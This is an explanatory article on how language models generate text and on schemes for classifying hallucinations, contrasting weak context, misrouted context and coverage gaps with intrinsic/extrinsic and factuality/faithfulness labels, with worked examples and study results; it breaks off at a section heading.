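# Types of hallucination in language models: weak context, misrouted context and coverage gaps

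## How language models generate text and when output is unsupported

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It computes the probability of each possible next word in a passage. A program then picks one, adds it to the passage and runs the network again. Chatbots and coding assistants generate text this way. Much of the output is accurate, but some is fluent, specific and made up, such as a wrong date or a citation to a nonexistent article. Researchers call this hallucination, though they disagree about what the word should cover, and they have proposed several ways of classifying the errors by cause.

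### From prompt to next word

The university textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates the generation loop with the phrase "So long and thanks for". Before the network can process the phrase, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English text has roughly one token per word, but other languages need more. For example, the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy has 12 words and 27 tokens.

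The model replaces each token with its token embedding, a fixed list of numbers. In GPT-2-small, an OpenAI model from 2019, the list has 768 numbers. The word "bank" gets the same embedding whether the sentence is about rivers or loans.

The lists then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in GPT-2-small. Each layer recomputes the list at every position and mixes in information from the tokens before it. A layer's output at a given position is called a hidden state. It is also 768 numbers long in GPT-2-small, but it depends on the whole text so far, so "bank" has a different hidden state after "the muddy river" than after "a loan from the".

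From the last layer's hidden state at the last position, the model computes one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits *z* into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "all" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If the program picks "all", the text becomes "So long and thanks for all". The network then runs again, and "the" gets 0.77. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end or reaches a length limit. Models that condition each new token on all the earlier ones are called autoregressive.

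The picking rule is a separate choice. Greedy decoding, the simplest rule in Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues' lecture notes *Text Generation* (2024), always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. It divides every logit by a number *T* before the softmax. Low values sharpen the distribution, high values flatten it, and values near zero give much the same result as greedy decoding. Applied to the four words above, the arithmetic looks like this:

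| Next word | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| the | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| your | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| that | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

If the four candidates are years and the top one is correct, greedy decoding gives the right year every time, while sampling at temperature 1 gives a wrong year 56% of the time. The network and its stored information are the same in both cases, so a single wrong answer is weak evidence about what a model has stored. Careful studies therefore ask each question more than once. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) used one greedy answer and five sampled ones per question. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) used eight sampled answers.

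No step in text generation checks whether the text is true. A wrong token stays in the input and affects the tokens that follow.

### What the weights hold and what the prompt supplies

The facts in a model's output can come from only a couple of sources. One is the weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. GPT-2-small has 124 million of them, and Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion. During pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the correct token more probable. A model that learns to continue "The author of *A Room of One's Own* is" with "Virginia Woolf" has stored that fact in some form. Information stored this way is called parametric knowledge. Researchers can't read a list of facts directly from the weights, so they mostly infer what a model has stored by asking it questions.

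The other place is the context, which is all the input the model has when it produces the next token. It includes the user's question, any pasted or retrieved documents, the conversation so far, the model's own earlier output, and usually a system prompt, which contains instructions that the developer puts before the user's text. Prompting changes the context and the network's internal activity but, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, not the weights. For example, if a user pastes a date into a chat, the date is available in that chat but isn't added to the weights.

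Readers often can't tell from the output whether it came from the model's weights or from the context. If a user asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*, the question doesn't contain the answer, so "Charles" and then "Darwin" must come from the weights. If the user first pastes in an encyclopedia entry about the book, the same two tokens could come from either the entry or the weights.

Whether a model "knows" a fact depends on how knowing is defined. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as *encoded* if the model can reproduce it when given the passage that originally preceded it. They count it as *known* only if the model correctly answers every one of several differently worded questions about it, including questions that reverse the relation. A fact can easily be encoded without being known.

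### Unsupported by what?

The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines hallucination as fluent, grammatical text that is "factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence". Inaccuracy and lack of support are two different tests. A slightly wider definition, which covers most uses of the term, is fluent output that lacks support in the source it should rest on. That source may be a text in the prompt, the training data, or the facts of the world. These sources can disagree, and when they do, whether the output counts as a hallucination depends on which one the judge has picked.

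*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a prompt states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and then asks where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher could call that a hallucination because it contradicts the supplied passage, while someone who works on general question answering could call it correct.

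*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) counts output as hallucinated when it is inconsistent with the input or the training data, and treats truth about the world as a separate matter, factuality. In one example, a user asks at the end of 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics were held, and a model whose training data ends in September 2023 answers Tokyo. The answer is false, because Paris hosted the Games that summer, but it agrees with the training data, so it doesn't count as a hallucination. In the reverse example, a document in the prompt claims that the 2024 Games took place on Mars, and the user asks where they took place according to the document. If the model answers Paris, the answer is true but hallucinated, because it contradicts the document.

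This distinction is useful because hallucinations and out-of-date answers need different fixes. A model can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer, but declining doesn't give it the newer information needed to correct an out-of-date answer.

Liu and colleagues address this by requiring the judge to declare the standard in advance. Their definition has a reference world, a rule for which source takes priority when sources conflict, and a function that marks each claim in the output as true, false or unknown. The output counts as a hallucination if at least one claim is false. This is tidier, but it still leaves a decision about how to treat claims marked unknown. In another of their examples, a retrieved document explains that Freedonia is a fictional country with no real capital, and the model replies with a capital city and a population of two million. The capital is false, but the population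 is unknown, so it would not count as a hallucination on its own.

RAGTruth, a collection of model responses in which human annotators marked the bad passages, uses a stricter rule. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) uses RAGTruth to label a response as hallucinated if any part of it lacks support in the supplied text, even if that part is true. An invented population for Freedonia would count as a hallucination under this rule. The stricter rule seems better for studying causes, because an invented figure that nobody can check probably arises in much the same way as one that people can check.

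Alansari and Luqman distinguish fiction from hallucination by intent. A story about an imaginary museum is not a hallucination if the user asked for one.

### One false sentence, three causes

Knowing that an output lacks support doesn't explain how the model produced it. For example, a model might write "The museum opened in 1911" when the user means the Tarnley Museum (an invented one), which opened in 1924.

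A user might type only "Write a sentence saying when the museum opened", with no museum named earlier in the conversation. The model may have stored Tarnley's date along with hundreds of others, but nothing in the prompt favors any of them. It outputs 1911, a believable year for a museum to open. This is **weak context**, meaning that the context does not contain enough information to determine which answer the user wants. The sensible output would be "Which museum?", but Jurafsky and Martin note that current models tend to avoid clarifying questions and make wrong assumptions instead.

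The user may instead have named Tarnley. The model learned the right date in training and answers 1924 when the question is worded differently, but this time it outputs 1911, the year the Fellgate Museum, also fictional, opened. This error is **misrouting**, in which the model has adequate context and the relevant knowledge but still gives a wrong answer.

The last version shows a **coverage gap**. The user names Tarnley, but the prompt doesn't give its opening date and the model never learned it, perhaps because no page in the training data included it. Some token still has to follow "opened in", and it will probably be a year unless later training has made a refusal more likely.

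The model produces the same wrong sentence in each case, but the fix depends on the cause. Naming the museum in the prompt fixes weak context but not a coverage gap. Simhi and colleagues argue that when the knowledge is in the weights, a different prompt or an intervention in the network's computation may bring it out. When it isn't, the model should consult an outside source or abstain. A developer who treats every wrong date as missing knowledge will spend money on more training data even when the model already has the date.

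The three-part wording comes from Matic Korun, an independent researcher in Ljubljana, who developed it over several papers in early 2026. Korun first defined the types by where tokens fall in a model's embedding space, in *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (2026), and called them center-drift, wrong-well convergence and coverage gaps. Korun's *From Prerequisites to Predictions* (2026) uses plainer terms, contrasting weak context with "strong but misrouted context". *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types* (2026), also by Korun, describes those two as "differing only in routing quality". The scheme classifies outputs by how they arose, regardless of whether they are true.

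Korun's second type is a bit looser than misrouting in the museum example. One prompt meant to trigger it, "The bank announced record levels of", could continue with deposits or river water. The prompt rules out neither reading, so by the definitions above it is closer to weak context.

Other researchers make similar distinctions under other names. Simhi and colleagues use HK- for hallucination without the needed knowledge and HK+ for hallucination despite having it. Calderon and colleagues distinguish encoding failure, where the model never stored a fact ("empty shelves"), from recall failure, where it stored the fact but cannot produce it when asked ("lost keys"). Neither pair covers weak context because both teams work with questions that have known answers, and Calderon and colleagues excluded any question that drew several different answers or needed clarification. Bang and colleagues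 list unseen or limited knowledge, modeling error, and contradictory or noisy data as sources of hallucination. If half the web pages about Tarnley give 1911 and half give 1924, it is hard to say which of the three museum stories applies.

Researchers often use probes to try to tell the causes apart. A probe is a simple classifier, usually a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, trained to predict some property, such as the type of error, while the language model's weights stay fixed. Bau Lab's tutorial *Auxiliary Models for Interpretability* cautions that an accurate probe proves that the hidden state contains the information in an easily readable form, but not that the model uses it.

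Researchers usually score probes and other error detectors by AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen error a higher score than a randomly chosen correct answer. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 0.8 means the detector ranks 80% of such pairs correctly, and 1 is perfect. AUROC alone doesn't determine how many false alarms to expect in use, because that also depends on how common errors are and where the operator sets the threshold.

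A probe for error types has to learn from labelled examples, so someone must first decide what caused each error. An incorrect sentence such as "The museum opened in 1911" reads the same whether the cause was weak context, misrouting or a coverage gap. This raises the questions of whether these are three different things and whether anyone can tell which one occurred.

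## Classifying errors by what the output conflicts with

Most researchers classify a hallucination by how the output conflicts with the source it should be based on, without first asking what caused the error. This approach comes from research on summarization and machine translation, where every output has a source text that a checker can compare it with.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic errors

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) gave the best-known early definitions in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. They studied systems that compress a BBC news article into one sentence, and counted any part of a summary that the article doesn't support as hallucinated. They called a hallucination *intrinsic* if it misuses material from the article and *extrinsic* if it brings in material from outside it.

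One of the articles reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and would probably face Sadiq Khan. A system's summary began "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". That error is intrinsic because the article mentions both Khan and the office but never says he had held it. Another summary called Goldsmith "Nigel", which is extrinsic. A third dated the election to 2016. The article doesn't give the year, so this is also extrinsic, even though the year is correct.

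Three annotators checked summaries of 500 articles. Depending on the system, 73% to 79% of summaries contained a hallucination that all three had marked. Extrinsic errors appeared in 63% to 72% of summaries and intrinsic errors in 17% to 20%. Over 90% of the extrinsic errors were false. The journalists' own summaries contained extrinsic material 73% of the time, presumably true background that the writer knew. The systems had learned from thousands of such examples, so it's not very surprising that they also added material.

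Maynez and colleagues also suspected a cause for each type, though they didn't test either one. They thought intrinsic errors come from a poor internal representation of the document, and extrinsic errors from a system that makes little use of the document and writes like an open-ended language model.

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) kept the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but changed the boundary between them. Intrinsic output contradicts the source, and extrinsic output is anything that the source neither supports nor contradicts. If an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary gives 2021, the error is intrinsic. If an article on COVID-19 vaccines doesn't mention China and the summary adds that China has started clinical trials, the addition is extrinsic, whether or not it is true.

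Ji and colleagues present this as the categorization of earlier work, including the 2020 study, but the two versions sometimes classify the same error differently. For example, the Goldsmith article neither confirms nor contradicts the claim that Khan was a former mayor. The 2020 study treats that claim as intrinsic, but it would be extrinsic under the survey's wording.

### Factuality and faithfulness

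Chatbot users often supply no document, so the output has no source to contradict. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes a different pair of categories. *Factuality* hallucinations conflict with facts about the world or can't be verified against them. *Faithfulness* hallucinations depart from what the user asked for or supplied, or are inconsistent with the rest of the output.

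Factuality errors are either contradictions or fabrications. A contradiction is a claim that conflicts with a checkable fact, such as crediting Thomas Edison with the telephone. A fabrication is a claim with no basis that anyone could check, such as saying that the construction of the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed.

Faithfulness errors come in three kinds. The model may ignore the instruction, for instance by answering "What is the capital of France?" when the user asked for the question to be translated into Spanish. It may misreport the context, as when a passage places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region and the model's summary puts it in the mountains. Or it may contradict itself, for example by reducing an equation to 2*x* = 8 and then concluding that *x* = 3.

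This division is still in use, for example in the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), but the two categories overlap. A summary that contradicts a user's accurate passage is both unfaithful and false. The meaning of "factual" also varies. Under the definition in *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), even a correct statement counts as a factual hallucination if nothing in the training data supports it.

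### One answer, several labels

In HalluLens (2025), Bang and colleagues reused the older terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but defined them by different sources. Intrinsic output is inconsistent with the input context, while extrinsic output is inconsistent with the training data and neither supported nor refuted by the context. If a user asks about Storyhouse, a nonexistent Hong Kong bookstore, and the model praises its collection of novels, the error is extrinsic.

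Because HalluLens does not use truth as a criterion, it excludes some errors that the factuality label covers. For example, a model may credit Edison with inventing the light bulb because its training data repeats that misconception. Huang and colleagues count this as a hallucination, but HalluLens does not, since part of the training data supports the claim.

The same wrong answer can receive different labels under different definitions. Alansari and Luqman illustrate intrinsic hallucination with a user who asks who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and gets the answer Charles Dickens. The exchange contains no document, so the "source" that the answer contradicts has to be the correct answer itself. Ji and colleagues noticed that question-answering research also treats world knowledge as the source. Under the HalluLens definitions, the Dickens answer is extrinsic because the prompt doesn't contain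 the correct answer, Jane Austen, and the training data surely does. Huang and colleagues would call it a factuality error.

The label can also change from extrinsic to intrinsic. If a summary adds a true date that the article lacks, Ji and colleagues would call the date extrinsic. Agnimo and colleagues, who use the HalluLens terms, count such additions as intrinsic because the supplied text doesn't support them.

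Later papers have also confused the definitions of "extrinsic". *The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) attributes the training-data definition to the 2022 survey, which doesn't contain it. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) defines extrinsic errors as inconsistent with "training data or reality", which merges the two standards that HalluLens was meant to separate. Comparing rates of "extrinsic hallucination" across papers therefore requires checking each paper's definition.

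### Eleven categories

Some researchers have tried to fix the vagueness with finer categories. In *HAD*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) divide factuality and faithfulness into five groups, split those into 11 categories, and train a model to assign them. The last column of the table gives the model's F1 score for each category. F1 combines how often the model is right when it uses a label with the share of cases deserving that label that it finds. A perfect score is 100.

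| Group | Category | What is wrong with the output | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness: instruction | Task type inconsistency | Performs a different kind of task | 63 |
| | Task requirement inconsistency | Breaks a requirement such as length, format or tone | 47 |
| Faithfulness: input | Contradiction with input content | Conflicts with the supplied text | 71 |
| | Baseless information | Adds something unsupported where the task allows no additions | 85 |
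| | Information omission | Leaves out something the task required | 71 |
| Faithfulness: internal | Contradiction within output content | Conflicts with itself or reasons badly | 74 |
| | Structural incoherence | Repeats itself, breaks off or falls apart | 90 |
| Factuality: contradiction | Factual recall error | Gets a single fact wrong | 36 |
| | Factual inference error | Confuses or misinterprets several facts | 27 |
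| Factuality: fabrication | Fabricated entity | Invents a person, object or concept | 81 |
| | Fictional attribution | Makes an unverifiable claim about something real | 70 |

In one example of baseless information, a model asked to correct the spelling in a sentence about a barking dog fixes the spelling but adds that the dog's enemy is a squirrel on a nearby branch. An example of a fabricated entity is the "Sapphire Lattice", an underwater crystal network that supposedly turns tropical seas turquoise.

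Almost all of the errors in the training data are synthetic. Xu and colleagues took correct outputs from existing datasets and prompted GPT-4o to insert one error of a specified category into each. GPT-4o then checked the results against written criteria, and 82% passed. This left about 90,000 examples, each labeled with the error category the researchers had specified.

For the test set, two of the researchers independently judged whether each inserted error fitted its intended category and met the other criteria. They agreed on 81% of items, but they were answering yes or no about a label they had been given. Two people who each said yes to a random three-quarters of the items would agree about 63% of the time. A user of the scheme would need to start from an unlabelled error and choose one of 11 categories, and the 81% figure doesn't measure how often two people would choose the same one.

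About a third of the items failed this check, and the researchers repaired them where they could. The final test set has 2,248 outputs, half of them with errors. The main model, a 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, distinguished flawed outputs from clean ones 89% of the time. When it had to choose the exact category or "no hallucination", its reported accuracy was 83%, but the per-category results imply only about 76%. A program that always answered "no hallucination" would score 50% on this task. On the flawed outputs alone, the per-category results imply that the model chose the right category about two-thirds of the time.

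The model scored worst on errors that take outside knowledge to detect. A repeated line in a recipe can be found from the text alone, but recognizing a wrong fact requires knowing the right one, and the model often missed factual errors. When the researchers added relevant Wikipedia passages to the input, the F1 score for factual inference errors rose from 27 to 52, but the score for factual recall errors rose only from 36 to 38.

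The name "factual recall error" is a bit unfortunate. The definition attributes the error to a model's inability to recall or access knowledge, but GPT-4o produced the examples by following an instruction to get something wrong, not by failing to recall anything. In one example, the answer to a question about where Lionel Messi plays now is "Barcelona". A model trained only on pages from before Messi left the club could give that answer even if its recall worked perfectly.

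### Types with known causes in machine translation

In at least one case, researchers traced types of output to causes by creating the causes themselves. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) looks at two kinds of very bad translation. A *detached* translation is fluent but unrelated to the source. For example, a German sentence about rigorous inspections became a speech beginning "blood alone moves the wheel of history". An *oscillatory* translation gets stuck repeating phrases. For example, a sentence about producing 30 million pizzas became a ramble about how the US "has been in the past two decades".

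The team trained small translation systems on 160,000 German and English sentence pairs. To the data for four of them it added about 21,000 mismatched pairs, in a different pattern for each. It then tested the systems on 21 sentences. These are the results for German to English:

- One system had seen the 21 German test sentences 1,000 times each, every time with a different unrelated translation. It produced oscillatory output for 16 of them.
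- Another had seen thousands of different German sentences paired with the same 21 English ones. It copied one of those English sentences word for word in 8 cases.
- A third had seen mismatched pairs with no repetition on either side. It hallucinated on 7 sentences but never oscillated.
- The system without added noise didn't hallucinate on any of them.

This is evidence that the form of an error can point to its origin, although the test used only 21 sentences and the first system had been trained to mistranslate exactly those sentences. The link is weaker outside the experiment. The same team found that adding one common word to the start of a sentence could also ruin a translation. This happened to 51 of the 100 training sentences that the systems had memorized most strongly, but to only 1 of 100 randomly chosen ones. A later study, *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural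 Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023), uses the single label "detached" for severe errors on both altered and unaltered sentences, so the label covers errors from both memorization and noisy data.

### Why a label is not an explanation

This table uses the Tarnley Museum, which opened in 1924, to show more generally that an error's label doesn't necessarily correspond to its cause. In each row, the user means Tarnley and the model gives 1911 as the opening date. The labels come from applying the HAD and HalluLens definitions.

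| Cause | What the user supplied | HAD category | HalluLens label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage gap | A direct question about Tarnley | Factual recall error | Extrinsic |
| Coverage gap | A leaflet without the date, and a request to summarize it | Baseless information | Intrinsic |
| Misrouting | A direct question about Tarnley | Factual recall error | Extrinsic |
| Misrouting | A leaflet with the dates of both Tarnley and Fellgate | Contradiction with input content | Intrinsic |
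| Weak context | A request that names no museum | Unclear | Unclear |

An error caused by a coverage gap gets one of two labels, depending on whether the user attached a leaflet. If no record of Tarnley's opening had survived, nobody could refute the date, and the answer to the direct question would be classified as a fictional attribution, even though the model would have done exactly the same thing.

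The direct questions show the reverse problem, because their answers get the same labels whether the model never learned the date or learned it but used Fellgate's date instead.

Weak-context errors fit these schemes worst. "The museum opened in 1911" is true of Fellgate, so a checker who sees only the request and the reply has no grounds for calling it false. The reply conflicts with what the user had in mind, which none of these schemes treats as a source.

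HalluLens applies one label, extrinsic hallucination, to errors with two different causes. Bang and colleagues test for it by asking questions about Wikipedia pages, which most models have probably seen in training, and they attribute wrong answers to modeling errors. They also ask about things that don't exist, where the problem is missing knowledge. They note that modeling errors can lead to intrinsic hallucinations too.

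A failed correction can change how an error is classified. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) describes a method that replaces unsupported names in a summary with names from the source text. When the method picks the wrong name, the summary is still wrong, but the error changes from extrinsic to intrinsic. The label doesn't indicate why the unsupported name appeared.

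### What a checker can verify

The labels are still useful. Huang and colleagues don't rely on them to reveal causes, which they list separately under data, training and inference. Labels have a large practical advantage because someone can usually assign them from the text and its sources, without access to the model. The annotators of the BBC summaries needed only the article and the summary to mark unsupported passages. The same method works on a commercial model whose weights are secret.

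Classifying errors by what the output conflicts with is enough for many purposes. For example, a hospital that uses a model to summarize patient notes has to catch an invented dose regardless of its cause, and it can do that by comparing the summary with the notes.

Some of these errors are easier to check for than others. Checking for faithfulness errors usually requires only the prompt and the output, while checking for factuality errors requires a reliable outside record. HalluLens's extrinsic errors are harder to check for, because outsiders can rarely search a model's training data. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in for that data, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. But a model that trained on a page may not have stored every fact in it.

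Identifying the cause of an error takes more work. To separate a coverage gap from misrouting in the Tarnley case, a researcher has to ask the model for the date in other ways. To recognize weak context, the researcher also has to check whether the prompt contained enough information to identify the museum the user meant.

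## Prompts that do not settle an answer (weak context)

A context is weak when it leaves open at least two materially different answers and gives no good grounds for choosing between them. A question that doesn't say which museum it means is fine if an earlier message named the museum.

To apply the definition, imagine a librarian who has read everything ever written but knows nothing about the user. If the user asks when the Tarnley Museum opened, the librarian can answer, so the context is adequate even though it doesn't contain the date. A model that gets this question wrong has some other problem. If the user asks when "the museum" opened, the librarian can't answer without asking which one, however much they have read.

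### Four kinds of missing information

Four different situations often go under the same name, and the librarian test separates them.

| Situation | Example | Can the librarian answer? | Weak context? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost empty prompt | "It is" | There is no question yet | Yes |
| Ambiguous question | "When did the Giants last make the playoffs?" | Only after learning which team | Yes |
| Missing detail | "Recommend a laptop" | Only after learning the budget and use | Yes |
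| Documents without the answer | "When did the Tarnley Museum open?", plus a leaflet that omits the date | Yes | No |

In the last row, the user's question is clear. The model can still answer if it has stored the date; otherwise, this is a coverage gap.

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) explains the difference between the middle two rows. With an ambiguous request, it is unclear which problem the user is posing, while with a missing detail, the problem is clear but a fact needed to solve it is absent. The missing detail is harder to notice because nothing in the wording shows that a fact was left out, whereas the wording of an ambiguous request contains the competing readings.

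*Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) adds subtler cases. A question about when the First World War "broke out" could be about the politics or the fighting, and a request for the "best" smartwatches gives no standard for judging them. Almost every question leaves something like this open, so the definition needs the word "materially". Whether a gap is material depends on who needs the answer, since a question clear enough for a schoolchild's quiz can be too vague for a historian.

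Weak context can combine with missing knowledge, because how ambiguous a question is in practice also depends on what information the model has. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) uses the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" A model with information about only one of the films has only one answer available, so it has no basis for asking which film the user means.

### How a model fills the gap

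A simple way to model the answer to an unclear prompt is as an average over readings, where *r* is one thing the user might mean:

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_r p(r \mid \text{prompt})\; p(\text{answer} \mid r, \text{prompt})$$

Suppose a model has stored the opening dates of three museums: Fellgate, Tarnley and a third. When a prompt asks when "the museum" opened, the model gives Fellgate a weight of 0.5, Tarnley 0.2 and the third museum 0.3, perhaps because more web pages discuss Fellgate. Greedy decoding then produces Fellgate's date, 1911, every time. A user who means Tarnley always gets the wrong date, even though the model has stored the right one. Sampling at temperature 1 gives that user a wrong date 80% of the time. Adding the word "Tarnley" to the prompt moves nearly all the weight to the museum the user means.

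If Fellgate's weight were 0.95, the model would give 1911 with high probability, so a confident answer doesn't rule out weak context.

In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave 16 open-weight models nearly empty prompts, such as "Actually," or bare punctuation, and collected 16,000 continuations from each model. They also left out the chat template, the markup that normally indicates that a user is addressing the model.

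Topics differed between model families. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming or mathematics in more than half of their outputs. Meta's Llama models tended toward literature, at 9% of outputs, followed by psychology and philosophy. Alibaba's Qwen models often produced multiple-choice exam questions. The share of outputs that collapsed into repetition ranged from 2% for DeepSeek to 10% for Qwen.

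Korun's idea of center-drift predicts common, generic words in this situation, but much of this text was quite specific. One GPT-OSS sample worked on an algorithm problem, apparently from a programming contest, and one Llama sample was a story scene with named characters. Content that is typical for a model can therefore be detailed. Kwon and Zou sampled at temperature 1, so greedy decoding might have produced blander text.

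### When a free continuation becomes a hallucination

If a model continues the prompt "The" with "museum opened in 1911", the sentence isn't a hallucination, because it doesn't contradict anything, answer a question or need to be based on a source. The same is true if a teacher asks for a sample sentence about a museum for a grammar exercise.

The sentence becomes a hallucination when a user who means Tarnley asks for the date and the model answers 1911 without comment. The reader will take it as a claim about a particular museum, and the model had no grounds for picking that date. "If you mean the Fellgate Museum, it opened in 1911" would be fine, because it states the assumption and is true.

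A harder example is a model that continues "The" with "The Fellgate Museum opened in 1950", which is false whatever the user wanted. Weak context is a poor explanation for this error, because once the model has written "The Fellgate Museum opened in", the context settles which date should follow. The wrong date must have another cause, such as missing knowledge.

Weak context is therefore a property of the input, and many outputs that follow it contain no error. For example, typing "It is" into a model creates the condition for a weak-context hallucination but doesn't necessarily produce one.

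### Documents that lack the answer

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches for documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls the context sufficient if the documents allow some plausible answer to the question. A judge can decide this without knowing the correct answer, and the context can be sufficient even if the documents are wrong.

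Weak context and insufficient context are different problems. A leaflet that omits Tarnley's date is insufficient even when the question is clear. Context can also be sufficient but weak. Joren and colleagues consider the question "What sport does Mia play?" with documents about two Mias, one who plays basketball and one who plays volleyball. They count this as sufficient because the documents answer the question for either woman. The context is still weak because it is unclear which Mia the user means, although a model could easily give both answers.

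The team labeled 115 difficult question-document pairs by hand. About 55% had sufficient context. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly, declined to answer or got wrong.

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Declined | Wrong | Insufficient: correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
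| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 | 4.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 73.1 | 19.2 |
| Gemma 27B | 71.4 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

All five models declined to answer much more often when the documents were insufficient, but Claude's error rate still rose from 3% to 37%, while GPT-4o's hardly changed. Only 52 questions had insufficient context, so each one accounts for about two percentage points in the rates for that group.

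On larger benchmarks, the leading models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly despite insufficient documents. Joren and colleagues give eight explanations, including answers already stored in the weights, lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, and partial clues in the documents that the model combined with stored knowledge. Only one of the eight involves an ambiguous question, where the model happened to guess the intended reading. The experiment is therefore mostly about missing evidence, with only a small part about weak context as defined here.

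*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) tests models on questions that the supplied material covers only in part. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model did so on 90%. Adding one sentence that told the models to stay within the material cut these rates to 0% and 6%. The added sentence had a small downside for the Llama model, which withheld an answer on 7% of the parts that the material did cover.

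### Supplying the missing detail

If weak context caused an error, adding the missing detail should fix it. The detail has to identify what the user wants without giving away the answer. For example, a fair test could add the name "Tarnley" but not a page that contains Tarnley's opening date, because that page would also fix an error caused by a coverage gap.

Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle ran a version of this test on four popular question-answering benchmarks. An automatic classifier, which had agreed with an expert's labels on 77% of a separate test set, flagged 16% to 53% of the questions as underspecified, depending on the benchmark. A language model then rewrote the flagged questions to add the missing information, and a different model answered both versions. The scores below are F1, which here measures how closely the words of an answer match the reference answer.

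| Benchmark | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, rewritten | Gemini 2.5 Flash, original | Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.0 | 57.3 | 38.8 | 50.0 |
| HotpotQA | 34.6 | 51.8 | 41.2 | 50.6 |
| TriviaQA | 75.8 | 83.6 | 76.0 | 74.4 |
| FRAMES | 24.4 | 41.6 | 37.1 | 46.5 |

Gains of 9 to 20 points on three of the benchmarks are good evidence that the models had already learned some of the answers. TriviaQA is the exception, probably because its quiz questions usually contain enough clues on their own.

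The researchers acknowledge that the gains are an upper bound, because the rewriting model had access to the reference answers. They found little word overlap between the rewritten questions and the answers, but a rewrite can give hints in other ways. Some of the reference answers are also doubtful. One question asks who wrote the piece known as "The Wedding March" or "Here Comes the Bride". Gemini answered Wagner, who wrote the second tune, but the benchmark accepts only Mendelssohn. A rewrite that steers the model toward Mendelssohn raises the score, but it doesn't show that the original answer was a hallucination.

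Scores on datasets other than TriviaQA also stayed below 60 after the rewriting. Some rewritten questions were still unclear, but many of the remaining errors could have other causes.

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with AI agents, which carry out computer tasks over many steps. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One version was complete, and in the other six the goal, the background information or the restrictions were ambiguous or missing. They ran five models in four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), for 20,160 runs in total. Agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with the complete version.

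| What the task leaves unclear | Success if ambiguous (%) | Success if missing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 25.0 | 12.5 |
| Background information | 27.8 | 19.4 |
| Restrictions | 33.7 | 0.0 |

Some of these failures aren't hallucinations, because the agent stopped to ask a question and the experiment never replied. The researchers estimated that if every agent that asked had received the complete instructions, the success rate with a missing goal would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6%. The rest of the gap comes from runs where the agent never asked.

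### When the details arrive late

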